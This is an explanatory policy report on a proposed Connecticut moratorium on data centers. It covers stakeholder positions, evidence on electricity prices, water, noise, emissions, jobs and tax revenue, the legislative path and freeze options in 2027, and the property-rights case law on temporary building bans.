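### Developers, unions and advocates

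A pause would not hurt all of Connecticut's developers. John Matheson, ReNew's chief executive, told Hartford Business Journal early in 2026 that the most viable projects in the state were "smaller, lower-impact facilities" that generate their own power. A pause with a high threshold would exempt his company and hold back much larger competitors. Thomas Quinn, who promoted the Millstone plan and opposed even a study in 2024, would have more to lose.

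The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that represents Meta, Amazon and other companies, faced a national backlash well before Duff's proposal. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that Dan Diorio, the coalition's vice president of state policy, said in January that the industry was "committed to being a responsible partner" to the places where it builds. OpenAI and Microsoft had recently announced efforts to limit energy costs for consumers.

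If companies will pay the full cost of serving them, Connecticut could accept their investment without raising anyone else's bill, and a pause would shut out those companies along with the careless ones. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when its finances change. Claire Coleman, the state's consumer counsel, wanted binding terms instead. In her testimony on the tax repeal, as recorded by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), she sought to balance "the benefits of data center growth with consumer protections" through special rates and connection standards. The state could adopt such regulations without stopping construction first.

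The building trades have backed data centers since 2021, and a pause would take work from their members if it delayed a project that was ready to start. Few projects in Connecticut are ready so far. The Cromwell project is large enough to provide a lot of construction work, but it still needs the town's approval. A pause in Connecticut would also make it easier for neighboring states to attract AI projects, which worried the carpenters' council in 2025.

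Environmental groups had asked mainly for permanent rules, such as efficiency standards. Duff's pause goes further because it would stop construction, but it would achieve less if lawmakers studied the subject and then did not pass the standards.

Both Republicans and Democrats have supported a pause. Holly Cheeseman, a Republican, called for one in Connecticut in 2024. Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman from South Carolina, has supported one in her state, and Frank Pallone, a Democrat from New Jersey, has called for a national moratorium, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, wanted to ban new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and make the industry pay for more of its infrastructure. Kristen Gonzalez,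 who sponsored New York's moratorium bill, expected Hochul's order to help other governors considering similar proposals.

The main approaches would have quite different effects on the largest project in the state.

| Approach | Who has supported it | Likely effect on the 300-megawatt plan in Cromwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statewide pause | Duff | Stops it for the length of the pause, unless the bill exempts it |
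| Bring your own power | Lamont, ReNew | Lets it proceed if its fuel cells meet the requirements |
| End the tax breaks | Fazio, Save the Sound | Lets it proceed without the 2021 exemptions |
| Special rates and financial guarantees | Coleman | Lets it proceed; matters less if it never uses the grid |
| Local zoning | Lamont | Leaves the decision to Cromwell |

Only a statewide pause or a refusal by the town would certainly prevent construction from starting. The other options set terms that Global Common might be able to meet.

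### Time to write the rules

The usual argument for a moratorium is that a developer can file an application faster than officials can write rules. Section 8-2h then lets the developer stay under the old zoning rules, and the data center may operate for decades. Groton used its pause as intended, to write permanent limits.

Brookings argues that moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight. It describes public concern about electricity rates, water and the environment as genuine, and says that blaming Chinese propaganda for the backlash misses the point. One risk of a moratorium is that legislators can tell their constituents they have acted while putting off harder decisions about who pays for a substation or how much noise a neighbor must tolerate.

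Since 2021, Connecticut legislators have considered standards for diesel generators, two studies and the "bring your own power" bill, but passed none of them. Supporters of a pause can argue from this record that the legislature needs more time. Skeptics can answer that it had five years when hardly anyone was building data centers and did not use that time.

The skeptics seem to have the better evidence. Lawmakers said interest in the 2026 bills faded once developers seemed to be staying away, and a pause would also remove the threat of an imminent project. A fixed end date would help, because legislators would know when applications could resume. They could also pass permanent rules in the same bill as the pause, as New York's legislature did in June.

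Legislators need less time to write rules on power supply than on water. The power rules are nearly ready, since House Bill 5469 passed its committee unanimously and legislators could reintroduce it in January. They could probably pass it as quickly as a moratorium. The rules on water are further behind, because the committee dropped water from the 2025 bill and House Bill 5469 dealt only with electricity. A pause to study water and noise is therefore easier to justify than a pause to reconsider whether large data centers should supply their own power.

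### State action and local choice

The AI Now Institute warns in *Bans and Moratoriums* that developers may respond to local restrictions by moving to nearby districts with weaker protections. It also points out that a data center's effects spread beyond the city or county that hosts it. The institute puts a statewide or regional moratorium first in its list of state-level measures, which it orders roughly from most to least powerful.

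Connecticut's experience offers some support for this concern. Quinn's companies pursued agreements in five towns, so Groton's refusal eliminated only one option. But he was already negotiating in the other towns before Groton acted, so this is not quite a case of a restriction driving a developer elsewhere. Some projects are also hard to move. A campus like the one in Cromwell needs a large industrial site close to gas pipelines, and few Connecticut towns have one.

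The same problem arises at the state border. If Connecticut turned away a grid-connected data center and the developer built it in Massachusetts, Connecticut would avoid the noise and local water use, but its residents could still pay more for electricity. The regional pause Duff called for in September would have addressed this, but a Connecticut bill cannot, and the failure of Moore's amendment suggests that Massachusetts is unlikely to help.

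A statewide pause would also take away towns' right to approve data centers. Since towns can already reject them, a town that doesn't want one would mainly benefit from not having to rush to write its own rules. Bozrah, which had a generous offer from NE Edge, and Naugatuck, whose mayor hoped to attract an off-grid data center, might want to decide for themselves.

Naugatuck has the stronger claim to an exception. If a data center connects to the grid, one town can collect the payments while customers across the region share the cost of the extra demand. An off-grid site would burden other towns less, though it could still pollute the air or compete for natural gas. Legislators could exempt only projects that meet conditions on power and water, as a rejected version of Maine's bill would have done. This would preserve some local choice, but someone would have to review applications during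 the pause.

### Pausing before anyone builds

Until late 2026, opponents could argue that Connecticut didn't need a moratorium, since high electricity prices had kept the largest developers away. A formal halt might also discourage smaller companies or persuade investors that the state changes its policies too often. Paul Ackert made a similar complaint about the 2024 study.

The Washington Examiner's *Maine’s idiotic moratorium on data centers* (2026) argues that green policies are far more responsible than data centers for Maine's high electricity prices, and blames Democrats for blocking gas pipelines into New England. Maine has so few data centers that they are unlikely to explain its current prices, but a moratorium addresses future demand. If the region is short of gas, a large new customer is likely to raise prices more than it would where fuel is plentiful. Such a shortage is a reason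 to build more supply and to be careful about adding demand before that supply exists.

Supporters can reply that a pause is least disruptive before a developer arrives, when nobody has bought land, hired engineers or promised a town new revenue. East Lyme was in that position when it passed its ban. Maine waited until Jay had a project, and that project was the reason its moratorium failed.

High prices may not protect New England indefinitely. Green Energy Consumers Alliance's *What is Massachusetts Doing About Data Centers?* describes the region as only partly protected. The group sees a risk that developers will look to New England next as data centers fill sites in Texas and in PJM, a grid that stretches from Delaware to Chicago. On-site power adds to that risk because it lets developers avoid some of the region's grid costs.

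Global Common's plan has weakened the arguments that a pause is needless and that it would be harmless. The developer wants to build what Pennello reports could be the state's largest data center, and a pause could now delay a real project. The harm would still be smaller than in Jay, where the developers already held several permits. In Cromwell, the town stopped the project before approving it.

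## The evidence on bills, water, noise, jobs and tax revenue

Electricity prices have dominated Connecticut's debate about data centers, and bills there were high before any large data center arrived. Consumers in the state spent an average of $2,485 on electricity in 2025, compared with $1,748 nationally, according to Hartford Business Journal's *CT had 2nd-highest electric bills in 2025, up slightly from 2024*. A large data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new equipment.

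### How a large new customer can raise other people's bills

The most direct effect is on the wholesale price of energy. ISO New England accepts offers from power plants, cheapest first, until it has enough to meet demand, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. Suppose customers are using 13,000 megawatts, roughly the region's average, at $50 per megawatt-hour. A data center then adds 300 megawatts, and ISO New England has to accept an offer of $52. The data center pays $15,600 for an hour of power, and the other customers together pay $26,000 more for that hour.

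The $2 increase is only an illustration. The actual increase might be close to zero on a mild spring night and could be far higher in a January cold snap. Household bills also take time to reflect price changes, because utilities buy much of their power in advance. Connecticut's contract with Millstone fixes the price of a large block of power, which should reduce the effect until 2029.

Customers also pay for the capacity that power plants commit at auction. The grid operator forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve margin and buys that many megawatts. If a higher forecast uses up the surplus, the price rises for all the capacity in the auction, not only for the extra megawatts. The forecast can include unbuilt data centers, so customers may start paying for them years before they open.

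A 300-megawatt site may also need new substations and stronger transmission lines, and if the developer does not pay for them, the utility recovers the cost from its other customers. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, ordered ISO New England to justify or change its rules. One of its concerns was that the rules did not do enough to make large customers pay for grid upgrades, according to the law firm Akin's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026).

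Green Energy Consumers Alliance thinks New England is better protected against the cost of wires than against higher supply prices. Industrial customers are already supposed to pay for the equipment they require, but the group says this doesn't always happen. It also says a special rate protecting households could still leave existing shops and factories paying more. Rhode Island's regulators recently ordered the state's main utility to file a separate tariff for large loads by the end of 2026.

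### How it can lower them

Much of what a utility spends on poles, wires and substations stays the same however much electricity it sells. A utility with $1 billion a year in such fixed costs and sales of 10 million megawatt-hours has to collect $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. If a data center drawing 300 megawatts all year joins the system, sales rise to about 12.6 million megawatt-hours, and the amount needed falls to about $79 per megawatt-hour.

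That helps only if the data center pays the standard rate and needs little new equipment. In this example, the benefit disappears once the data center adds about $263 million a year in new costs. It also shrinks if the utility offers a discount to attract the data center. A site that never connects to the grid, as Global Common seems to intend in Cromwell, would pay nothing toward the existing wires.

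### What happened in PJM

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, compares the results of each capacity auction with what they would have been without data centers. In the auction for the year starting June 2028, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges, or 38.2%, according to the monitor's *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Over four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46.2% of charges.

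Most of this demand does not exist yet. The forecast for the latest auction included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand, of which 16,436 were not already in PJM's historical figures. Utility Dive reported that unbuilt data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction. If some of these projects never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

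Capacity is only part of the price of power, so data centers have a smaller effect on the total. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, and Monitoring Analytics attributed $11.11 of that, or 9.7%, to data centers' effect on capacity prices. For a household using 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, that would be about $137 a year if the utility passed on the full amount.

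The same wholesale cost had been $76.16 a year earlier, so data centers' effect on capacity explains at most 29% of the increase. Energy prices, which spiked in January 2026, explain more of it. But the monitor's estimate excludes whatever data centers added to energy and transmission costs, as Utility Dive (2026) noted when reporting a similar figure for January through July. The full effect could be well above 10%.

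The design of PJM's capacity market also affects what customers pay. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) calls data centers the main cause of current risks to PJM's supply, but it also concludes that one-year price signals alone are not enough to attract new power plants. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to buy capacity in a separate auction instead of the ordinary one, so their demand would no longer raise the price other customers pay.

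### What studies of retail prices found

Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025, however, that faster growth in electricity sales was associated with lower average prices for customers, at least until 2024. That does not prove that growth lowered prices, because data centers may choose places where power is cheap.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, tried to separate the two explanations in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026). It used an econometric analysis that adjusts for where developers chose to build, and concluded that data centers modestly lowered average US retail rates between 2015 and 2024. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it depends on how well the adjustment works.

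LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), updated in July, extends the Berkeley laboratory's data through 2025. It covers what drove prices from 2019 onward and separately examines the "varied impacts of load growth on prices." The variation matters because a national average can fall while customers in one crowded region pay more.

The retail studies and the PJM figures cover different periods, which helps explain why they seem to conflict. PJM's first auction with a large data center effect covered the year that began in June 2025, after the institute's study period ended. Demand also grew slowly for most of the study period. National consumption rose only about 6% from 2019 to 2025, according to Columbia University's literature review *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, although it grew 2.6% in 2024 alone. A new customer can spread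 fixed costs over more electricity sales while the grid has spare capacity, but is more likely to raise prices once the region needs new power plants faster than anyone can build them.

Neither body of evidence supports the strongest claims about bills. University of Michigan professor Ben Green told the Harvard Gazette that people who live near data centers see their bills go up "often by a factor of two or more." An increase of $11.11 in a wholesale cost of $114.50 is a serious expense, but far less than a doubling.

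### New England's forecast

Data centers play little part in New England's official forecast of electricity use. ISO New England expects annual use to rise about 9%, from 116,679 gigawatt-hours in 2026 to 127,660 in 2035, Utility Dive (2026) reported. Its growth forecasts have been falling, and in 2024 it expected a 17% increase by 2033.

The 2026 forecast was the first to estimate large loads separately. It covers only two projects, which could together draw at most 285 megawatts, according to ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026). One is a 200-megawatt data center in the Boston and northeastern Massachusetts zone. *Final Draft 2026 Large Load Forecast* (Rojo, 2026) shows that the other is an 85-megawatt electrification project in Connecticut, so the forecast includes no large data centers in the state.

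ISO New England also discounts the power that developers request. It counts a project that has only signed a study agreement at 60% of its stated size, then counts data centers at 70% of what remains because they rarely use all the power they request. The 200-megawatt data center therefore counts as 84 megawatts. Together, the two projects add about 110 megawatts to peak demand in the 2030s and use about 800 gigawatt-hours a year from 2030 to 2035. The data center probably accounts for a little under 600 gigawatt-hours of that, or less than half of 1% of the region's electricity in 2035.

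Electric vehicles and electric heating matter far more. ISO New England's estimates for 2035 are 7,074 gigawatt-hours for vehicles and 7,165 for heating (American Public Power Association, 2026). Electric heating also shifts demand toward winter, when gas pipelines are under most strain. *ISO New England Regional Update* (Johnson, 2026) shows the winter peak rising from 20,483 megawatts in 2026 to 26,411 in 2035, close to the summer peak.

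A single large campus running at a full 300 megawatts all year would use 2,628,000 megawatt-hours (300 × 8,760 hours). Connecticut's utilities and suppliers sold 27,351,355 megawatt-hours in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Connecticut Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). The campus would use the equivalent of 9.6% of that, or 7.7% if it averaged 80% of its maximum power.

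| | Gigawatt-hours a year |
| --- | --- |
| All large loads in ISO New England's forecast, 2030–2035 | about 800 |
| One 300 MW site running all year | 2,628 |
| Electric vehicles in New England, 2035 | 7,074 |
| Electric heating in New England, 2035 | 7,165 |
| All electricity sold in Connecticut, 2024 | 27,351 |
| All electricity used in New England, 2026 | 116,679 |

One campus would use about 2.3% of New England's electricity. That share is a better guide to the effect on prices than the campus's share of Connecticut's electricity, because the wholesale market is regional. The campus's demand would still equal nearly a quarter of the demand growth that ISO New England expects from all sources by 2035.

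The forecast could miss such a project for some time because it includes only loads of at least 20 megawatts with a formal study agreement. That rule excludes nearly all of the 2,000 to 7,000 megawatts that Eversource's planners described in February. The rule is a sensible precaution, but Rojo (2026) warned in June, in *Planning for Large Loads in New England*, that large loads can come online in one to two years, while power plants and transmission lines take many years.

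### Whether PJM's experience carries over

New England has more spare capacity than PJM. Demand has been flat or falling for a decade, supply has generally exceeded it, and transmission lines are largely uncongested, according to ISO New England's *Informational Report* (2026), filed with FERC in July. One data center is less likely to use up New England's surplus than thousands of megawatts of data centers were to use up PJM's.

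New England is also changing its capacity auction. It used to buy capacity three years ahead, and it has already bought enough to last until May 2028. After that, it plans to hold auctions shortly before each season, if FERC approves. Forecasts made a few months ahead should include far fewer data centers that never get built than forecasts made three years ahead, so New England's customers would be less exposed than PJM's to the cost of buying capacity for them.

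ISO New England wants to go further and exclude new large loads from the capacity requirement. These loads would have to bring their own new capacity, much as Lamont had proposed for Connecticut. ISO New England filed its first set of rules with FERC on November 13, 2026, and the detailed capacity rules will follow in 2027, according to its *Large Loads Integration Key Project* (2026).

The November filing covers sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the transmission system. According to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026), a site would get firm service, meaning power at all times, only after it had designated new capacity and the necessary grid upgrades were complete. Until then, it could take interim service for up to seven years, or longer if the upgrades took longer. ISO New England could make interim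 customers cut some or all of their demand whenever the local price went above $250 per megawatt-hour, which currently happens in about 1% of hours.

These rules would protect other customers well against shortages and higher capacity costs. They would do less to limit energy prices, because an interim customer could still draw power in the other 99% of hours and push the market toward more expensive plants, possibly for seven years before any new capacity opened. The proposal needs FERC's approval and would take effect on June 1, 2027.

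Gas plants produced about half of New England's electricity in 2025, and in winter they compete with home heating for limited pipeline space. The region's wholesale prices are already close to PJM's, at a forecast $64 per megawatt-hour for summer 2026 against $69. PJM's 38% share of capacity charges is therefore a poor prediction for New England. The larger risk there is probably higher winter energy prices, and a campus running on gas fuel cells could contribute to them without taking any power from the grid.

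### Water

Without reporting rules, a Connecticut town has to estimate a data center's water use from its design, mainly from how the site gets rid of heat. Evaporating water carries heat away efficiently, and removing one megawatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1,500 liters, or 390 gallons.

A 300-megawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would evaporate about 2.8 million gallons of water in a day at full load. At 300 gallons per household, that equals the daily use of more than 9,000 homes, well above the number in Cromwell. The site would need additional water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

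Few sites in Connecticut's climate would need that much all year, because outside air can do most of the cooling in cold weather. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, use almost no water in any season, but they need more electricity on hot days and their fans make noise. A town could be misled by the term "closed loop," which usually means that the liquid flowing past the chips stays in its pipes. The equipment that releases the heat outdoors may still evaporate water.

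An annual average also does not show water use on the days that matter most to a water utility. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when lawns are dry and reservoirs may be low. A summer limit on daily withdrawals would protect other users better than an annual limit.

### Noise

In a December opinion piece, *Make CT a noise control leader again*, Ziffer (2026) called noise the by-product "most likely to corrode people's lives" and asked Connecticut to bring back and fund its Office of Noise Control. The state generally limits noise from an industrial site to 61 decibels at a neighboring home by day and 51 at night, but someone still has to measure the sound and enforce the limits.

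Decibels are logarithmic, so ten identical machines are 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. If a single cooling unit reaches a house at 40 decibels, about the level of a quiet library, a hundred of them at the same distance would produce 60. That is within the daytime limit but above the nighttime limit of 51. In open ground, noise drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the house would have to be nearly three times as far away to get below the nighttime limit.

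Besides building farther from homes, developers can reduce noise by running more fans at lower speeds. Slowing a fan by 20% cuts its noise by about 5 decibels, and the roughly 25% more fans needed to move the same air add back only one. Walls, mufflers and putting the cooling equipment on the far side of the building also help. The consultants who told Bozrah that modern controls could deal with the sound may well have been right, provided the developer pays for those controls and the town requires them.

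Residents may still complain about a data center that meets the noise limit. The usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound, which travels far and passes through walls easily. A steady hum can bother people at a level they would hardly notice from passing traffic, and it doesn't stop at night. A town could set a separate limit for low frequencies and measure the background noise before construction begins.

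### Backup generators and on-site power

The project near Massena, New York, would have about one diesel generator for every 2 megawatts. At that ratio, a 300-megawatt site would have around 150. The generators would normally run only for tests and outages, so their annual emissions could be modest even though their hourly emissions would be substantial.

The federal Tier 2 standard allows the largest diesel engines to emit 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, 300 megawatts of generators would release about 2.1 tons an hour. All of Connecticut's power plants released 4,807 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2024, according to the EIA, an average of about 0.55 tons an hour. While running, the data center's generators could release nearly four times as much pollution as the state's power plants do in an average hour. The stricter limit of 0.72 grams in Connecticut's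 failed 2021 bill would have cut the generators' emissions to about 0.24 tons an hour.

Under ISO New England's proposal, the number of hours that backup generators run would matter more. A data center on interim service that had to leave the grid 1% of the time would be off it for about 88 hours a year. Running Tier 2 diesel engines for all of those hours would release about 186 tons, or 21 tons at the stricter limit. Air permits usually restrict the use of emergency engines for this purpose, and an operator could instead use batteries or postpone some computing. A rule that rewards flexible demand still needs to be paired with a rule on diesel. Green Energy Consumers Alliance argues that Massachusetts lacks one, because the state's framework for data centers does not prohibit fossil-fuel backup generators.

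Fuel cells avoid most nitrogen oxide emissions but still emit carbon dioxide. A fuel cell that turns half the energy in natural gas into electricity emits about 800 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of 541 pounds for Connecticut's power plants. Millstone's nuclear reactors keep that average low. A 300-megawatt campus running on such fuel cells at full output all year would emit about 950,000 metric tons, equal to nearly 9% of the state's power plant emissions in 2024.

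### Jobs

Data centers create far more work during construction than afterward. Green told the Harvard Gazette that construction lasts a year or two and that an operating data center often needs only 20 to 50 people. He said some construction workers are local union members but others come from out of state. Green is a critic of the industry and was summarizing research in an interview, so his range is weaker evidence than a payroll audit. It is consistent, though, with the fact that most of the equipment runs unattended.

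A very large campus with several buildings would need more people, and one using 300 megawatts could plausibly support a few hundred jobs. Security guards, electricians and cooling technicians would make up much of the staff. Software developers can work anywhere, and Green thinks data centers bring nearby businesses few of the benefits that other industries do.

The value of the construction jobs depends on whether local workers already have work. If electricians and carpenters in Connecticut are unemployed, as many were in 2021, a large project gives them wages they would not otherwise earn. If they are busy, some would move from other projects, and the net gain in jobs would be smaller than the number of people on the site.

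### Tax revenue

Virginia and Georgia gave up more than a billion dollars in revenue in a year through data center tax breaks, according to Green, and about 35 states offer such breaks. In June 2026, Massachusetts stopped accepting applications for its own sales tax exemption until it has stronger protections in place.

Data centers have few permanent jobs, so the state would find it hard to recover the revenue lost to these exemptions through income tax. A 100-megawatt site in Connecticut could save about $12 million a year in sales tax on electricity alone. Fifty workers earning $100,000 each would pay the state roughly $250,000 a year in income tax. Even 500 such workers would pay only about a fifth of the waived sales tax. As with the 2021 tax breaks in general, the waived tax is a loss only if the site would have been built in Connecticut without the exemption.

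Towns have more to gain, since a data center adds a lot of taxable property and almost no new schoolchildren. Connecticut towns assess property at 70% of its value. If a 300-megawatt campus cost $3 billion and the tax rate were $25 per $1,000, its owner would owe $52.5 million in the first year. NE Edge's agreement with Waterford averaged $7.7 million a year for a site of similar size, about 15% of that amount. The payment is close to the tax on a $400 million investment, the minimum for a 30-year exemption there.

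One advantage of a fixed payment is that it can give a town steadier revenue than property tax. Servers lose most of their value within a few years, and the property tax revenue from them falls too unless the owner keeps buying new ones. A fee agreement can guarantee the same amount every year, as long as the company stays in business and the town has negotiated for payments to continue if the data center closes.

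## How a statewide pause could become law in 2027

Duff can introduce his bill once the legislature convenes on January 6, 2027, and both chambers would have to pass it by June 9. He does not appear to have published a draft as of early December 2026. The November election improved his chances because Democrats now have more than enough seats to override a veto by Governor Lamont, and Duff will probably have a more powerful job.

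### The new legislature

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will hold 33 of the 36 Senate seats. The other three senators form the smallest Republican caucus in the state's history (Brown, 2026, *Sen. Rob Sampson to lead smallest GOP caucus in CT history*). On election night, House Democrats projected that they would hold at least 111 of 151 seats, with some races still too close to call (Pazniokas, 2026, *Blue wave crashes over CT General Assembly*).

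| | Senate | House |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 33 of 36 | At least 111 of 151 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill if everyone votes | 19 | 76 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 24 | 101 |
| Democrats who could vote no without blocking an override | 9 | At least 10 |

These margins probably overstate the risk to Lamont. Democrats already held two-thirds of both chambers after the 2024 election, according to NBC Connecticut's *Democrats gain seats in legislature, securing veto-proof majority*. Still, a broad AI bill that passed the Senate in 2025 failed in the House because Lamont threatened a veto, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025). Many Democrats evidently did not want to fight a governor of their own party.

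Three people from the earlier disputes have seen their Senate roles change. Rob Blanchard, the Lamont aide who spoke in favor of "bring your own power," won an open Senate seat, according to *Senate Democrats Win Largest CT Senate Majority Ever* (CT Capitol Dispatch, 2026). Heather Somers, the Groton Republican who defended 30-year tax agreements in 2021, lost her seat. Rob Sampson, who called those tax breaks corporate welfare, now leads the Senate Republicans.

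### What Duff would control

A Senate majority leader decides with the president pro tempore which bills senators debate and when, so he can bring a favored bill to a vote or let another die without one. He cannot make a committee approve a bill or the House take it up. The 2024 study bill, for example, passed the Senate while Duff was majority leader but never got a House vote.

Duff will probably move from majority leader to president pro tempore when the full Senate votes on opening day. Martin Looney, the current president pro tempore, is retiring in January, and Democrats endorsed Duff and House Speaker Matt Ritter as their top leaders on November 5 (Pazniokas, 2026, *Democrats endorse Matt Ritter, Bob Duff to lead General Assembly*).

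In that post, Duff would appoint the Senate's committee chairs and could refer bills to committees. He and Ritter could also sign an emergency certification to send a pause straight to the floor, as leaders did with the 2021 tax breaks. Duff would still depend on Ritter, who has similar power over the House.

### From January to June

The 2027 session suits a bill like Duff's better than the 2026 session would have. In odd-numbered years, the session lasts five months instead of three, and individual members can introduce bills on any subject. Members usually start with a proposal of a few sentences, which a committee can then have lawyers draft in full, so the first version of Duff's bill may leave most of the important details open.

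A moratorium bill would most likely go to the Energy and Technology Committee, which handled the main data center bills from 2024 to 2026. Jaime Foster will be its new House co-chair, according to *Rep. Jaime Foster to take over as Energy Committee co-chair* (Pazniokas, 2026). Connecticut's committees have members from both chambers, so she will lead it with a senator. A pause on zoning approvals could also go to the Planning and Development Committee, and one on environmental permits to the Environment Committee. Each additional committee is another place where the bill could stall, as the repeal of the tax breaks did in 2026.

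The committee would hold a public hearing before voting. In 2025 it heard the AI data center bill in February and approved a substitute on March 18. A similar schedule is likely in 2027. Both chambers would then have to pass identical text. If the House changed the Senate's version, the Senate would have to vote again before the session ended.

Legislators could also put a pause in the two-year budget legislation they must write in 2027. That would help if a crowded calendar kept a separate bill from getting a vote, but members who support a pause might vote against adding it if it threatened a budget deal.

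Lamont would have five days, not counting Sundays and holidays, to act on a bill that reached him during the session, or 15 days if it reached him after adjournment. If he did nothing, it would become law without his signature. If he vetoed it after adjournment, legislators would return for a veto session of up to three days.

It is unclear whether Lamont would veto a pause. He has ruled out the largest sites but is open to developers that supply their own power. A pause that exempted self-powered data centers would fit that position, but it would exempt the 300-megawatt campus in Cromwell.

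The bill also needs to state a starting date, because Connecticut laws normally take effect on October 1 otherwise. That would give developers almost four months after the session to file applications. Legislators can avoid this by making the pause effective on passage, which, unlike in Maine, requires only a simple majority.

### What the state could freeze

If a developer built a 60-megawatt data center on industrial land, it would be 15 times the size of the site planned in Bristol and might have about 30 diesel generators. With only evaporative cooling, it would evaporate about 560,000 gallons of water a day at full load.

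Freezing zoning approvals would stop this project most directly. Towns get their zoning powers from the state, so legislators can suspend those powers for data centers. The wording would have to cover every municipality, including New Haven, which zones under its own special act rather than the general zoning statute. Even then, a zoning freeze might not stop an existing data center from increasing its load to 60 megawatts if the increase needed no new town approval.

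Freezing DEEP permits would work less reliably. Taking more than 50,000 gallons a day from a river or well generally requires a state permit, but a developer could buy water from a utility that already has one, or install dry coolers. Connecticut also lets many emergency generators operate under standard rules without individual permits. A site with thirty large engines would probably still need some overall approval, but the developer could use batteries instead.

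Large construction sites also generally have to register with DEEP for stormwater runoff. A bill that froze these registrations for data centers would block most large new buildings, whatever their cooling or backup power, but it could miss renovations inside existing buildings.

A freeze on utility connections would cover both the new building and the renovation if they needed more grid power, but not a data center running entirely on its own fuel cells. To block that project's power supply, legislators would also have to freeze the Siting Council's approvals. Under current law, the council approves fuel cells through a shortened procedure unless it finds a substantial adverse environmental effect.

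| Approval frozen | New 60 MW building on the grid | Existing data center expanded to 60 MW | New 60 MW building with its own fuel cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town zoning | Stops it | Misses it if it needs no new approval | Stops the building, but not approval of the power plant |
| DEEP generator and water permits | Stops it unless the design avoids them | Misses it if existing permits suffice | Stops it only if it needs those permits |
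| Utility connection | Stops it | Stops it if it needs more grid power | Misses it |
| Siting Council approval of power plants | Misses it | Misses it | Stops the power supply |

These outcomes are inferences from how the approvals work now, and a bill could change them. The broadest approach would combine several freezes, as New York's February bill did. A narrower precedent is Connecticut's 2026 law barring the Siting Council from approving solar facilities in two towns.

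### Size, expansions and pending applications

A threshold of 20 or 50 megawatts would cover the hypothetical project, but a threshold of 100 megawatts would not. A developer could try to avoid a 50-megawatt threshold by putting up two 30-megawatt buildings, so the bill could apply the threshold to the combined demand of buildings on neighboring land that share power equipment or a developer.

The bill also has to define how it measures a data center's power. If it counted only power from the grid, a 60-megawatt site could install 45 megawatts of fuel cells and stay below a 20-megawatt threshold. Counting all the power a site can use would prevent this and let the bill cover expansions and conversions to AI.

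A pause would be harder to apply to pending applications, because section 8-2h protects developers who file before the rules change. Duff's bill would be public for several months before it became law, which would give developers time to file. Legislators could remove that protection for applications filed after a fixed date, such as the bill's introduction. A developer who had already spent money on a complete application would have a stronger complaint about fairness than one who rushed to file after hearing about the bill.

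A zoning freeze must also suspend the deadlines for deciding applications. Connecticut law treats a site plan as approved if a commission does not reject or modify it in time, usually within 65 days. If the bill only told commissions not to act, a developer could argue that the town had approved the plan by missing the deadline.

### Who studies, and what ends the pause

The subjects Duff wants lawmakers to study include rates and infrastructure, where PURA has the expertise, and water and noise, where DEEP does. The Day reported that the 2024 study proposal would have had PURA work with DEEP, the Office of Consumer Counsel and ISO New England. Connecticut can direct its own agencies but probably could not compel ISO New England to do a state study, so the bill should not make the end of the pause depend on its help.

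The study needs specific instructions, especially on water. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the cloud more moratoriums on data centers* describes a bill in another state that requires a report on how much cooling water data centers use, where it comes from, and what they discharge.

If a one-year pause began in June 2027, agencies would need to finish their work by about January 2028 for legislators to pass rules before it expired, because the 2028 session runs only from February 9 to May 3. A two-year pause would let legislators also use the longer 2029 session, but it would hold up developers, including those who could meet strict standards, for another year.

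The condition Duff set in September could make the pause indefinite. A fixed end date would prevent that, but it could let projects resume without new rules. Legislators could combine a fixed date with default rules, such as those in House Bill 5469, that would take effect if they passed nothing else in time.

### Property rights and temporary building bans

A landowner might argue that a pause takes private property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a land-use plan. Owners who had hoped to build homes argued that losing all use of their land, even temporarily, automatically entitled them to compensation.

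The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. It reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land regains its value when the ban ends. Courts must instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The majority did not set a maximum length but suggested courts might view moratoriums longer than a year with "special skepticism." The dissenters thought a ban on all use could require compensation even if the government called it temporary.

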